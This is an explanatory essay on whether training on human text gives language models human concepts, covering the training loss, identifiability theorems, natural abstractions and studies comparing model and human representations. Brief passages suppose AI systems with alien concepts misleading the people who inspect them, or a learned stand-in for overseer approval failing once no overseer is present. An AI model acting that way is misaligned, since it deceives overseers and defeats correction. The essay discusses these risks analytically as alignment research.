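# Does training on human text and human judgement give AI models human concepts?

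## What is the claim about human text and human concepts?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from enormous amounts of human-written text and then, in part, from people's ratings of their answers. One argument in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend) is that such a model must end up with human concepts, because human meaning is all its training signal contains. The supposed result can be called the *human-semantics prior*, a bias in the trained model towards the concepts and meanings that people use.

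Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether a website is safe to browse. The model learned the word "safe" from millions of sentences in which people call websites, ladders and investments safe, or warn each other off them, rather than from a programmer's definition. A model with a very different notion of what the word covers would predict those sentences badly. According to this argument, the chatbot's notion must therefore be roughly the human one.

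### How a language model learns

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Leo Gao points out in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) that one common vocabulary has four tokens for "tree", depending on whether the word starts with a capital letter and whether a space comes before it, but no separate tokens for the word's different meanings.

In *next-token prediction*, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives the token that did follow a little more probability next time. Training lowers the *loss*, which here is the average surprise at the true next token, −log₂ P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), measured in bits. The surprise is 1 bit if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave a probability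 of 1 in 1,024. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, applies this process to a vast body of existing text.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token rather than a concept. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, give the example "this website is safe to browse", which could also have ended in "visit" or "surf". Ordinary pretraining treats those alternatives as wrong. When they trained models to predict sets of related tokens instead, the models more closely matched human judgements of which words are similar. This suggests that learning which token comes next is somewhat different from learning what people mean, though the evidence comes only from tests of word similarity.

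*Post-training* covers all training after that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three methods. In the first, developers train the model to imitate chosen answers. In the second, people compare answers, and developers train another model (the *reward model*) to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The third and newest method uses an automatic check instead of human ratings, such as a software test that the model's code must pass. This kind of signal is called a *verifiable reward*.

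Lambert shows the difference with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the definition of a common year. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Alignment researchers borrow the term *ontology* from philosophy and use it to mean the set of concepts with which a person or a model represents the world. A forester's ontology includes species and age classes, while a small child's has big trees and little trees. Researchers have to infer a language model's ontology from its behaviour or from activity inside the network, because there is no list of its concepts to consult.

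### Why "prior"

In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence. A bias learned from pretraining data is a prior in this sense relative to post-training, which starts from the pretrained network. Lambert notes that learning from ratings needs a strong starting point to work at all. The base model in the example above had already learned the president's name, but it had not learned to answer the question and stop.

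Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay on what predictive training produces, uses "prior" in a related sense. It describes such training as inference over "the prior of the training distribution". The prompt is evidence about what kind of text this is, and the model continues it accordingly. Both usages differ from *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes training prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well. A network has inductive biases whether or not it is trained on human text.

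### A guarantee or a tendency

In some versions of the argument, any network that predicts human text well enough must have human concepts, whatever its design. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo floats a view of this type, that learning a natural language is the same thing as acquiring the ontology the language carries, and thinks parts of it are correct. Other versions claim only that this tends to happen. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect human concepts to figure in Claude's thinking "by default", because the model learned from text that people wrote.

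The claim that training gives models human concepts "by default" is much easier to meet than the claim that it guarantees them. A single network that predicted human text well using nonhuman concepts would disprove the guarantee, and whether such a network could exist depends on what the training loss leaves unconstrained. The same network would be little evidence against the default claim, which depends on how often training produces such networks and under what conditions.

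### Four things "human concepts" might mean

The phrase "has human concepts" runs together at least four claims:

1. *Outputs.* What the model produces is in human terms.
2. *Representation.* The model can represent human concepts. Something inside it tracks what people mean by "tree" or "promise".
3. *Computation.* The model computes with human concepts and few others.
4. *Goals.* Whatever goals the model has, human concepts frame them.

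After pretraining, the claim about outputs is close to true by construction, apart from the log files and other machine-made text that Gao notes in the training data. But we can infer little from it about the model's internal computation. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) offers a deliberately extreme case of an AI that models everything, including people, as quantum fields. It could pass a written exam by working out which marks on the paper would lead the physical system known as the grader to award points. The answers would be in good English, but the AI would not have used any English concepts to produce them. Wentworth does not expect anyone to build this AI, and the case shows only that human-like outputs do not guarantee human concepts in the computation behind them.

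People disagree least about whether models represent human concepts. Gao argues that representing how people sort things into trees and non-trees, including their mistakes, helps a model predict what people write. In that representation, a sufficiently convincing fake tree counts as a tree. A commenter under Wentworth's post adds that a system with nothing in common with human ontology could not use human books and would have to work out science from scratch. Several of the pessimists in that discussion grant that a capable AI will understand people perfectly well.

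Whether the model *computes* in those concepts is a separate question. Gao describes how most of its circuits could predict the world in some non-human ontology while a smaller set predicts people in more human terms. Another commenter compares this to an adult who easily understands a four-year-old's theory that the government does bad things because there are bad people in it, but never uses that theory.

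A model built like that would need a *translation layer*, a part that turns its internal representations into human language and back. One participant in the same discussion expects training on so much English to produce a solid translation layer. By Occam's razor, the participant then expects the ontology behind that layer to lean towards an English speaker's. The first argument rests on the training data and supports the claim about representation. Only the second would support the claim about computation, and it is weaker because it relies on a guess about inductive bias, that the simplest way to produce English is to think roughly as English speakers do.

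As Del Rivo puts it, an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world, so a machine that maximises paperclips must have some concept of a paperclip. But an AI can have a concept without having a corresponding goal. For example, it can predict how people would score an outcome without aiming to bring about outcomes that score well.

When a model has only been pretrained, it is unclear whose goals the claim is about. Conjecture distinguishes the predictor from the characters it simulates. The same network can write a smuggler's plans in one text and a customs officer's in the next, and it has no stake in either. The claim about goals has a clearer subject once post-training has turned the predictor into an agent with one fairly stable character. Even then, a goal in human terms is not necessarily a good one, since human concepts include revenge.

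### Why shared concepts matter

Most methods of steering a model rely on the assumption that it shares human concepts. For example, Wentworth discusses an instruction to optimise a company in a way its owners would accept after long deliberation. The AI's concepts of "company" and "accept" might match the owners' in every case that training covered but differ *off-distribution*, that is, in situations unlike those cases. Oversight relies on the same assumption, since a person who approves an answer judges it in terms of human concepts, while training may reinforce some other feature of the answer.

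Interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity, depends on finding concepts there that a person can recognise. Del Rivo compares a network with alien concepts to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and tries to explain it. Alien concepts would also make it easier for a system to mislead the people inspecting it.

Wentworth argues that if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, instruction-following would fail, corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it) probably would too, and interpretability would be reduced to weak rules of thumb. If most human concepts do translate, and the translation is not too long, all three remain possible. Anthropic already relies to some extent on this second possibility, since Askell and colleagues give their expectation about human concepts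 as a reason for describing Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom".

### Shared data or a shared world

An older reason to expect AI systems to share human concepts does not involve human text. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, sets out the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that many different minds modelling the same world converge on largely the same concepts. It has three parts: most physical systems have a short summary that contains everything relevant to things far away from them; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

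The standard example is a gas, modelled as balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about where the balls started grows until their individual positions and speeds can't be predicted. Only the number of balls, the volume and the total energy remain predictable. Anyone who wants to predict the box from outside will end up using those quantities, even if they have never read about physics.

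The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts shared concepts because the world is shared, while the human-semantics prior predicts them because the training data come from humans. Both predict that a language model will have the concept of an apple. They differ for a system that learns only from raw sensor readings, where the first still predicts human-like concepts and the second makes no prediction. They also differ for concepts that people invented for their own purposes. Del Rivo's example is the pawn in chess, which nobody would think up except to play the game. An alien would have no reason to form this concept from physics, but a model that reads enough about chess will learn it.

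*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) treats these as layers of one shared environment: physics, then the scale at which a creature lives, then its senses, then human language for systems that learn from human data. On this view, visiting aliens would already have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects, and would acquire concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises by studying Earth or training on human records. The essay also warns that this kind of agreement may be fragile. Image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs can label an apple a toaster after a change people barely see.

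It is hard to tell from existing models which explanation is correct. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which four MIT researchers proposed in 2024 and which is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis. One of the four, Minyoung Huh, gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. He found that the two groups' internal representations grew more alike as the models became more capable. Phillip Isola, the senior author, explains this by saying that both are "shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros of Berkeley objects that the pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

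*An Ontology of Representations* extends that objection by arguing that even a collection of every existing dataset would show the world as people have chosen to measure it. This seems right for language models. Their text is both about the world and made by people, so both hypotheses predict that the models will contain human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis has also been criticised, including in *Natural Abstractions*, which formally proves several of Wentworth's results and then questions the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

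### Where the dispute began

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a founder of the alignment field, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In item 33 he asserts that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use", and says the contents of GPT-3, then a leading language model, are very probably alien. In item 32 he argues that words only trace human thought and that the processes underneath are not recorded in any dataset, so a model cannot learn them by straightforward imitation.

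Two years later, Wentworth looked for the one difference in belief that would explain most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gave that view a 10 to 20% chance of being right, and wrote that a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in a world where natural abstraction fails. Yudkowsky replied with a more qualified position than item 33 suggests.

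Wentworth's post was about the shared world and did not argue from human data, but readers did in their replies. One said that the natural abstraction hypothesis need not be true in general but is true of language models, because they learn from human texts. Another wrote that models trained to predict internet text "were distilled from humans and they think similarly".

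## What does a loss built from human text constrain, and what does it leave free?

People usually put the argument from human text to human concepts in a sentence or two. Written out in steps, it looks roughly like this:

1. The text that a language model learns from contains human meaning and nothing else.
2. Training rewards a model only for what helps it predict that text.
3. A model can't predict the text well unless it has the concepts its writers used.
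4. A model that has those concepts will make its predictions with them.

If all four claims hold, a model that predicts human text well must use human concepts. The claim about what training rewards is the easiest to check, because it follows from the formula for the loss.

### What the loss measures

Imagine a corpus with many sentences that begin "The mango was golden and smelled sweet, so the cook called it". The next word is "ripe" nine times out of ten and "unripe" the rest of the time. (Treat each word as one token.) Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives it. The model's average surprise is the sum of p(x) × log₂(1/q(x)) over all tokens x, and this sum splits into two parts:

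L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the *entropy* of p, the sum of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)). It is the surprise that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the cook is not fully predictable. For the mango it is 0.469 bits. KL(p‖q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)). It measures the extra surprise from predicting with q when the true distribution is p, and it is zero if q matches p on every token and positive otherwise. A model that gives "ripe" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.522 bits, of which 0.469 is entropy and 0.053 is divergence. The loss on a whole corpus is the average of this loss over all its contexts.

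Training can't change H(p), which depends only on the text, so it can lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p. If the cook chooses words the same way for mangoes bought on Tuesday and mangoes bought on Wednesday, a model can treat the two days alike without raising its loss. If the cook is fussier on Wednesdays, treating the days alike raises the loss, and the increase depends on how much fussier the cook is and how often Wednesday mangoes come up. So it is true that training rewards only distinctions that change the probability of some token, either the next one or a later one.

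But p is a distribution over tokens, so it depends on everything that affects which tokens appear. What the writer meant is a large part of this, but so are the writer's habits, the events they describe and the spelling checker. Predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky has argued.

### Leakage

The same arithmetic gives a precise sense to *leakage*, the learning of regularities that people have not put into words. Let C be a context and X the token that follows it. Let g(C) stand for every feature of the context that people have a name for, such as its topic, its language, its tone and whether the mango is golden. Let f(C) be any other feature. A model that uses only the named features can't get its loss below H(X | g(C)), the entropy that remains in the next token once those features are known. A model that also uses f can get down to H(X | g(C), f(C)). The difference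 is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(X; f(C) | g(C)) = H(X | g(C)) − H(X | g(C), f(C))

If this is above zero, learning f can lower the average loss by exactly that many bits per token. Leakage means learning such an f. The formula doesn't depend on whether people have a word for f.

Suppose restaurant reviewers answer the question "Would I go back?" with "Yes" or "No". Among reviews that share every feature people have a name for, half the answers are "Yes", so a model that uses only named features has an average loss of 1 bit per answer. Now suppose a pattern of sentence lengths and commas that nobody has ever described splits those reviews into two equal groups, with 90% "Yes" answers in one and 10% in the other. A model that uses the pattern has an average loss of 0.469 bits per answer, which is 0.531 bits lower.

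The definition is imprecise about what it means to have a name for a feature. Any f is computed from the context, and people can in principle spell out the whole context token by token. If that counted as naming, g(C) would contain everything and leakage would be impossible by definition. So "has a name for" must cover only features that people do pick out with a word or an established phrase, not everything they could describe in a few hundred pages. There is no sharp line between the two, so leakage is a matter of degree. An unnamed feature may also be easy to grasp once somebody points it out.

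A positive value also doesn't show that a network will learn f. Its capacity is limited, and a feature that saves half a bit in one context out of a million lowers the average loss by only 0.0000005 bits. The network should learn strong regularities first, and people have named many of the strongest, since they coin words for distinctions they often need to talk about.

Still, if human text contained only human meaning, I(X; f(C) | g(C)) would have to be zero for every unnamed feature f. That is very unlikely, because human vocabulary would have to capture every regularity in what people write, including regularities in their own behaviour that they have never noticed.

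Swapping f and g in the formula gives the loss a model would add by ignoring the named features. A model in which nothing corresponded to "ripe" or "safe" would do worse on an enormous number of sentences. In that sense, the premise that good prediction requires human concepts is about right. But it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because "having the concept" here means only that the model's predictions change where a person applying the concept would use different words.

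### Two rules with the same loss

In another version of the mango example, colour and smell always agree in the corpus, so every golden mango smells sweet and every green one has no smell. The cook calls 90% of the golden mangoes "ripe" and 10% of the green ones. One model has learned to give "ripe" a probability of 0.9 if the text describes the mango as golden, and 0.1 otherwise. Another has learned the same rule with "sweet-smelling" in place of "golden".

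The colour model and the smell model both have an expected loss of 0.469 bits. This equals the entropy, so no model can do better, and more sentences from the same source would not distinguish them. If someone then writes about a green, odourless mango that a trader has painted gold, the colour model gives "ripe" a probability of 0.9 and the smell model gives it 0.1. At most one of them has the cook's concept of ripeness, and we can't determine which from the loss.

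Real corpora are more varied than this example, since people do write about painted fruit, wax fruit and having a cold. If the cook goes by smell, each painted mango in the corpus adds about 2.5 bits to the colour model's loss. Varied text therefore excludes many wrong rules, which is a good reason to expect large models to have better concepts than small ones. But if one context in a million involves a painted mango, the colour rule raises the average loss by only 0.0000025 bits. It doesn't raise the loss in situations that no text covers, so what the model does there depends on its inductive bias.

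The loss constrains a model's outputs but, with one exception, not its internals. The exception concerns the last step of a typical language model, where the network turns the context into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and compares it with another list for each token, the token's *unembedding*. The better the two match, the more probable the token. *Linear identifiability* is a known result about models of this type. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities in every context, their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, meaning one set is a rotated, stretched or sheared copy of the other. According to *All or None* (2024), this guarantee relies on both models using lists of the same length and on a *diversity condition*, which says roughly that the embeddings and unembeddings use every available dimension.

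This would support the claim that predicting human text fixes a model's concepts if models matched p or each other exactly. Real models never do, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that getting close is not enough. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them and still have embeddings that are far from being linear transformations of each other.

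The construction starts with a model that groups its contexts in clusters, one for each likely next token. A second model has the same clusters in a shuffled arrangement, so that contexts where "apple" is likely to come next lie beside those for "anvil" instead of those for "pear". Scaling up the unembeddings in both models makes each give almost all the probability to the right token in every context. The second most likely token still differs between the models, but its probability is now so small that the difference hardly affects the divergence. The scaling does not change the embeddings, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

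As a corollary, if each input in the data has only one correct label, two models can both get as close as you like to a perfect loss and still have dissimilar representations. But in human text, most contexts have many plausible next words, so the loss also depends on a model's second and third choices, and the result matters less for language models than for image classifiers. Nielsen and colleagues found that some pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that inductive bias constrains representations in ways the loss does not.

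A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), shows that two models can have identical embeddings and a divergence of only 0.002 but dissimilar unembeddings.

All these results concern the final layer. A network can compute the same embedding in many ways, and even exactly equal predictions would not determine which one it uses.

### A predictor made of quantum fields

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the extreme version of the two mango rules, an AI that simulates the whole world, including people, as quantum fields. Whatever outcome training rewards, this simulation predicts it better than any theory of what people mean does, so Wentworth sees no reason why training would also push the AI to use human concepts. Anyone giving the AI an instruction would have to specify it in terms of quantum fields.

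A commenter replied that this seems harmless, because an AI that can predict people perfectly can work out whether a person would count something as "the company" or as "accepting" a plan, and act on the answer. The reply led to a long exchange between a defender of the thought experiment and a sceptic who approached it as a machine-learning engineer.

The defender's main point is that predicting an overseer's approval works only while there is an overseer to predict. During training, the system learns to predict a physical event, namely the sounds or keystrokes with which a real overseer approves or disapproves. After deployment, it acts in many situations with no overseer present, so "Would a person accept this?" becomes a question about a judgement that nobody makes. The model has to answer it using some internal stand-in for the overseer, and training checked that stand-in only in cases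 where a real overseer was present.

The sceptic didn't see why the person's absence should matter. Suppose the AI uses quantum fields because they help it predict books by a brilliant moral philosopher. Then reading the philosopher's opinions out of a simulation is a core skill that training has tested repeatedly. One could simulate the philosopher and ask about any moral dilemma, which would be about as good as an upload of the philosopher's brain.

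According to the defender, this assumes that the model learned to track the philosopher in the simulation. Training only penalises outputs that differ from the text, so the model might instead have learned to predict sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher was speaking, or the state of the transistors in a computer that held the philosopher's books. On the training data, those give exactly the same tokens as the philosopher's beliefs. But if the philosopher later leaves the room, or somebody wipes the computer, the model goes on predicting the air or the transistors, and its outputs are no longer moral philosophy or anything coherent.

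The sceptic answered that engineers routinely check for this kind of failure by testing the trained model on data they held back. Ordinary training also does little to reward a model for locating the server that holds a document. If a model did well on old data and badly on everything written afterwards, its developer would notice, lose money and fix it. The sceptic suggested calling the problem "accidental omniscience" instead of alien concepts, because a model with ordinary concepts could have it too.

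I think the defender has the stronger argument about held-back data. It normally comes from the same source as the training data, so any coincidental link between the philosopher's opinions and the air in the room will appear in both. The hardest cases also produce no data to check against, because if no overseer looks at a decision, there is no record of what the overseer would have said. But the sceptic seems right that the problem doesn't depend on alien concepts, since it arises in the mango models with concepts as ordinary as colour and smell.

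Another commenter questioned whether there is a single set of human concepts for an AI to find. People use a thermostat without deciding whether it "wants" its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, because all three descriptions fit in normal use. A very capable AI might likewise deal with people without ever needing to settle which account of their goals is correct. The reply was that people differ from thermostats in this respect, because there are facts about which outcomes would satisfy a person, including outcomes that never occur. Even if such facts exist, the loss depends on them only through what people write.

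### Computing power and simplicity

Nobody could build the quantum-field predictor, because simulating one philosopher at that level, let alone the world, is computationally intractable. Its defender agreed; the case was meant to show the worst that could happen. But the limit on computing power rules out only this alternative to human concepts. It doesn't rule out alternatives that need less computation, such as the smell rule, which takes no more computation than the colour rule.

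Two further replies are about what it takes to produce English. The first answers Wentworth's argument for doom, in which a model with a foreign ontology would need a translation of human concepts too long to fit into the system. The sceptic pointed out that this is hard to square with a system that routinely represents people and predicts what they write. If a model with a foreign ontology produces fluent English, it already contains a translation that fits.

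Alignment may need a different translation, however. Training tests how well the model gets from its internal state to the next token, on text like the training text. To follow an instruction such as "keep the company honest", the model has to go in the other direction, from an English phrase to whatever in its ontology corresponds to honesty, and it has to do this correctly even in situations that no text describes. Success at predicting text is evidence about whether the model can do this, but doesn't prove that it can.

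The other reply appeals to Occam's razor, assuming that training favours simple networks. A model that works in roughly human concepts needs those concepts and a short translation into words. A model that works in alien concepts needs its own concepts and a long translation, and it also needs the human concepts to predict what people will say. That takes more room to store, so training would favour the first model. This seems to me the best argument that predicting human text leads to computing in human concepts.

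How well an appeal to simplicity works depends on what "simple" means. If it means the length of the shortest program, the laws of physics do very well, since they would fit on a few pages. A program built on them would also have to specify the universe's starting state and where in it to find the writer, but its core ontology would be simpler than English. Running that program would take far too much computation, however, because a language model does a fixed amount for each token. The relevant kind of simplicity is therefore closer to needing little computation with the parts available, and it is much less obvious what that favours. People developed their concepts under the limits of small working memories, bodies and one lifetime of reading, and a network has different limits.

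Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy. One commenter, who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, assumes that the human world-model has a certain amount of prediction error. An AI that didn't need to predict better than that could use human concepts, but the commenter expects that an AI with far less error would have to use a very different ontology. On this view, Occam's razor favours human concepts in a modest predictor, but less so as the predictor improves. The loss, H(p) + KL(p‖q), doesn't include this tradeoff. It has no term for simplicity, so two networks with the same predictions have the same loss even if one is much more complicated.

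### Why "the same data" proves too much

Some defenders of the human-semantics prior argue that people and language models should end up with similar concepts because both learn from much the same data, have similar objectives, and roughly approximate ideal statistical reasoning.

This reasoning would apply equally to a predictor that is nothing like a person. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method of prediction that requires unlimited computation. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts by weighted vote. If it were given the same text as a language model and predicted the same tokens, its statistical reasoning would be perfect, while the language model's would only be approximate. It would contain an enormous collection of programs, some of them simulating whole universes,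 yet the short argument implies that it should have extremely human concepts.

Those universes would include people, and the method would predict human text by, in effect, simulating the people who wrote it. But a system can contain simulated people without being like a person, as the quantum-field predictor showed.

Solomonoff induction is impossible to run, so the objection leaves open whether real language models resemble people. But it shows that shared data and a shared objective don't establish the resemblance without further evidence about how the learner works. That evidence could concern limited computation, the architecture or the training algorithm, or it could come from looking directly inside the network.

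### When a translation must exist

Two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Equal predictions therefore don't guarantee shared concepts in general, but they may guarantee that some concepts are shared. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's problem and works out which ones.

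In this setup, Alice and Bob each have a statistical model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and their predictions agree exactly. Each model also contains a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity that explains the observations and plays the part of a concept. A latent only has to satisfy *mediation*, which means that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For example, once one knows how a die is loaded, one roll gives no further information about another. The problem is to find when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

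Alice's latent must also satisfy *redundancy*, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties *natural*. The temperature of a gas is natural because two distant parts of the gas are independent given the temperature, and a thermometer in either part will measure it. The result still holds approximately when both conditions are nearly met.

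Redundancy is necessary if Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's whatever Bob chooses. Bob may choose any latent that mediates, and X₁ itself qualifies, because once X₁ is known it gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂ alone.

This gives the human-semantics prior some support. Many everyday concepts affect many parts of a text at once. A long article about a football match reveals its topic in nearly every paragraph, and any model that accounts for how the paragraphs relate to each other must contain enough information to recover the topic. The theorem also suits concepts better than the results about embeddings do, because it doesn't assume a particular kind of network.

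The proof shows, though, that the guarantee requires very little of Bob. It holds even if his only "concept" is the raw data in X₁. It also holds for the quantum-field predictor, because its detailed account of every particle determines the temperature. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Bob may never compute it, and it could be very long.

The mangoes show another limit. In the tidy corpus, colour and smell always agree, so each can be inferred from the other, and the colour model's latent and the smell model's latent are both natural. The theorem therefore makes them equivalent on that corpus. But the painted mango has probability zero there, and the equivalence doesn't cover events of probability zero.

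### A theorem about human-interpretable concepts

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to derive human concepts from next-token prediction. Liu, Gong and colleagues use an identifiability theorem to address whether this kind of prediction is enough to learn human-interpretable concepts from data. Such a theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the data determine the hidden variables up to some harmless transformation.

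In the paper's model, a set of hidden variables c generates both the context x and the next token y of each piece of text. The paper takes these variables to be human-interpretable concepts, such as topic and sentiment. Each variable has a limited number of possible values, and the variables may influence one another in any pattern. Once c is fixed, x and y are independent.

The theorem needs several further assumptions:

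- The language model has learned the true probabilities of the next token exactly, which would take enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation.
- The diversity condition holds for the unembeddings. This calls for a set of reference tokens with one more member than the embedding has dimensions.
- Context and next token together almost reveal the hidden variables. If ε is the probability that the best guess about c is wrong, ε must be close to zero.
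- Swapping one reference token for another barely changes what one should believe about c, whether or not one has also seen the context.

Under these conditions, the embedding of a context is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)] + b

The bracket is a list of the log-probabilities, given the context, of each possible combination cᵢ of concept values. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. This means the model's last layer holds a linear mixture of the log-probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the combinations of concepts behind the text.

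This would explain why researchers can often find a simple direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a concept like "in French". In the paper's simulations, a simple classifier could recover the hidden variables from the trained network's representations. It became more accurate as the number of observed variables grew, as the theorem predicts, because more observations provide more information about c. The classifier also worked across randomly generated patterns of influence among the concepts.

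The description of the hidden variables as "human-interpretable" is an assumption that the proof never uses. The proof would still hold if "topic" and "sentiment" were replaced with causes that no person has ever noticed. The theorem shows that a good enough predictor represents whatever generated the text. If only human concepts generated it, the model recovers those, but if unarticulated regularities also contributed, the model recovers them too, in the same linear form. The theorem therefore can't support the premise that text contains only human meaning, because without that premise nothing follows from it about human concepts in particular.

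The theorem also depends on its other assumptions. As the paper notes, a speaker's intent or tone may leave no trace in a sentence, in which case ε is not close to zero and the formula has an extra term that need not be small. The condition on the reference tokens is plausible for "the" and "of", but less plausible for hundreds or thousands of tokens at once, because some will be words like "goalkeeper" that nearly determine the topic. Nielsen and colleagues have also shown that, within the family of models the theorem covers, models that come close to the true probabilities without reaching them can still have widely different representations.

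Even if every assumption holds, different beliefs about the concepts can produce the same embedding. The list in the formula has an entry for each combination of concept values, so 20 yes-or-no concepts already give 1,048,576 entries, which the matrix A maps to an embedding with perhaps a few thousand numbers. Liu and colleagues leave the problem of separating the mixture into individual concepts for later work. Like the results on embeddings, the theorem describes only the last layer, not how the network computes it.

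### What the loss secures by itself

A model with a low loss on human text has human concepts in one of the phrase's four possible senses, the one about outputs. If KL(p‖q) is small, the model writes much as people do, at least in contexts like those in the corpus.

A loss built from human text establishes part of the claim about representation. Wherever a human concept affects what people write, a model with a low loss must carry enough information to reflect that effect. The loss doesn't determine whether that information is in one place, as it might be in a person who has the concept, or spread across a simulation of physics.

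In a reply to Wentworth under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects trouble with what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings as well as on the world. "Easy to understand" is one, and human values are largely of this type. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort, and so have no category of things that are easy for it to understand. Wentworth, answering a year and a half later, thought that "easy for a human to understand" may well be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict people, but agreed that an AI wouldn't use it internally as people do. People use the concept to decide what to read next, while a predictor needs it only to forecast when people will complain. Both uses fit the same text equally well, so a text-prediction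 loss gives no reason to expect the human one.

The loss constrains a model's goals even less. L(q) depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so any two goals that lead to the same predictions have the same loss.

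## Do language models turn out to use human concepts inside?

The training loss doesn't determine which concepts a network uses, so researchers have had to study trained networks to find out. Some compare how a model arranges its concepts with how people arrange theirs. Others examine the network's individual parts and try to work out what each one does. The comparisons show a large overlap, with differences in fairly predictable places. Work on the individual parts looked discouraging for years, but in 2026 several groups found them much easier to interpret than researchers had expected. Both approaches are better at detecting human concepts than at detecting anything else.

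### Measuring the overlap

Most people can supply the word "moon" when given the description "Earth's natural satellite". In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models this task, using objects from a research database called THINGS. Each prompt listed example descriptions with their words, then a description for the model to name. The main model, LLaMA3-70B, had only been pretrained, so human ratings did not influence its results. It gave exactly the right word 79.51% of the time after one example and 89.45% after 24.

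A model could do well here by memorising dictionary entries. To test this, Xu and colleagues put a false example into the prompt, pairing a description with a random word, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the random word. As they added correct examples about other objects, the model increasingly gave the true word instead. They take this as a sign that the model works out a concept from its relations to other concepts. But the model may simply have inferred from the other examples that the task was to give things their real names.

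They then looked at the list of numbers inside the network after it had read each description. They compared these lists for every pair of objects to make a table of which objects the model treats as similar. The table hardly depended on the prompt once there were enough examples. The table built with 24 examples had a correlation of 0.970 with the one built with 120. Across 67 models, those that named more than 70% of the objects had similar tables, while the tables of those that named less than 50% differed from one another.

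The comparison with people used several sets of human judgements. Two older methods served as baselines. FastText gives each word one fixed list of numbers, and DeConf gives one to each sense of a word.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | DeConf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings for word pairs | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
| Predicting which of three objects people pick as the odd one out | 52.41% | 43.49% | 49.71% |
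| Sorting objects into human categories | 90.64% | 77.86% | 85.13% |

On the odd-one-out task, guessing would be right a third of the time, and people disagree so often that even an ideal predictor would reach only 67.67%. LLaMA3-70B gets about 56% of the way from guessing to that ceiling. That is impressive for a model that learned only from text, since the people were looking at pictures. But DeConf gets about 48% of the way, so a large language model isn't needed for much of this agreement.

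The model did better on ratings along a single scale, such as how fast various animals are. Xu and colleagues tested 52 pairings of a category with a feature, and the median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.817. The correlation was weakest for the age of clothing.

The model's numbers also predicted brain activity in people who were looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions worked in many visual regions, especially those that respond to categories such as faces or places. This shows that the model's numbers and those regions carry some of the same information, though the brain and the model may process it differently.

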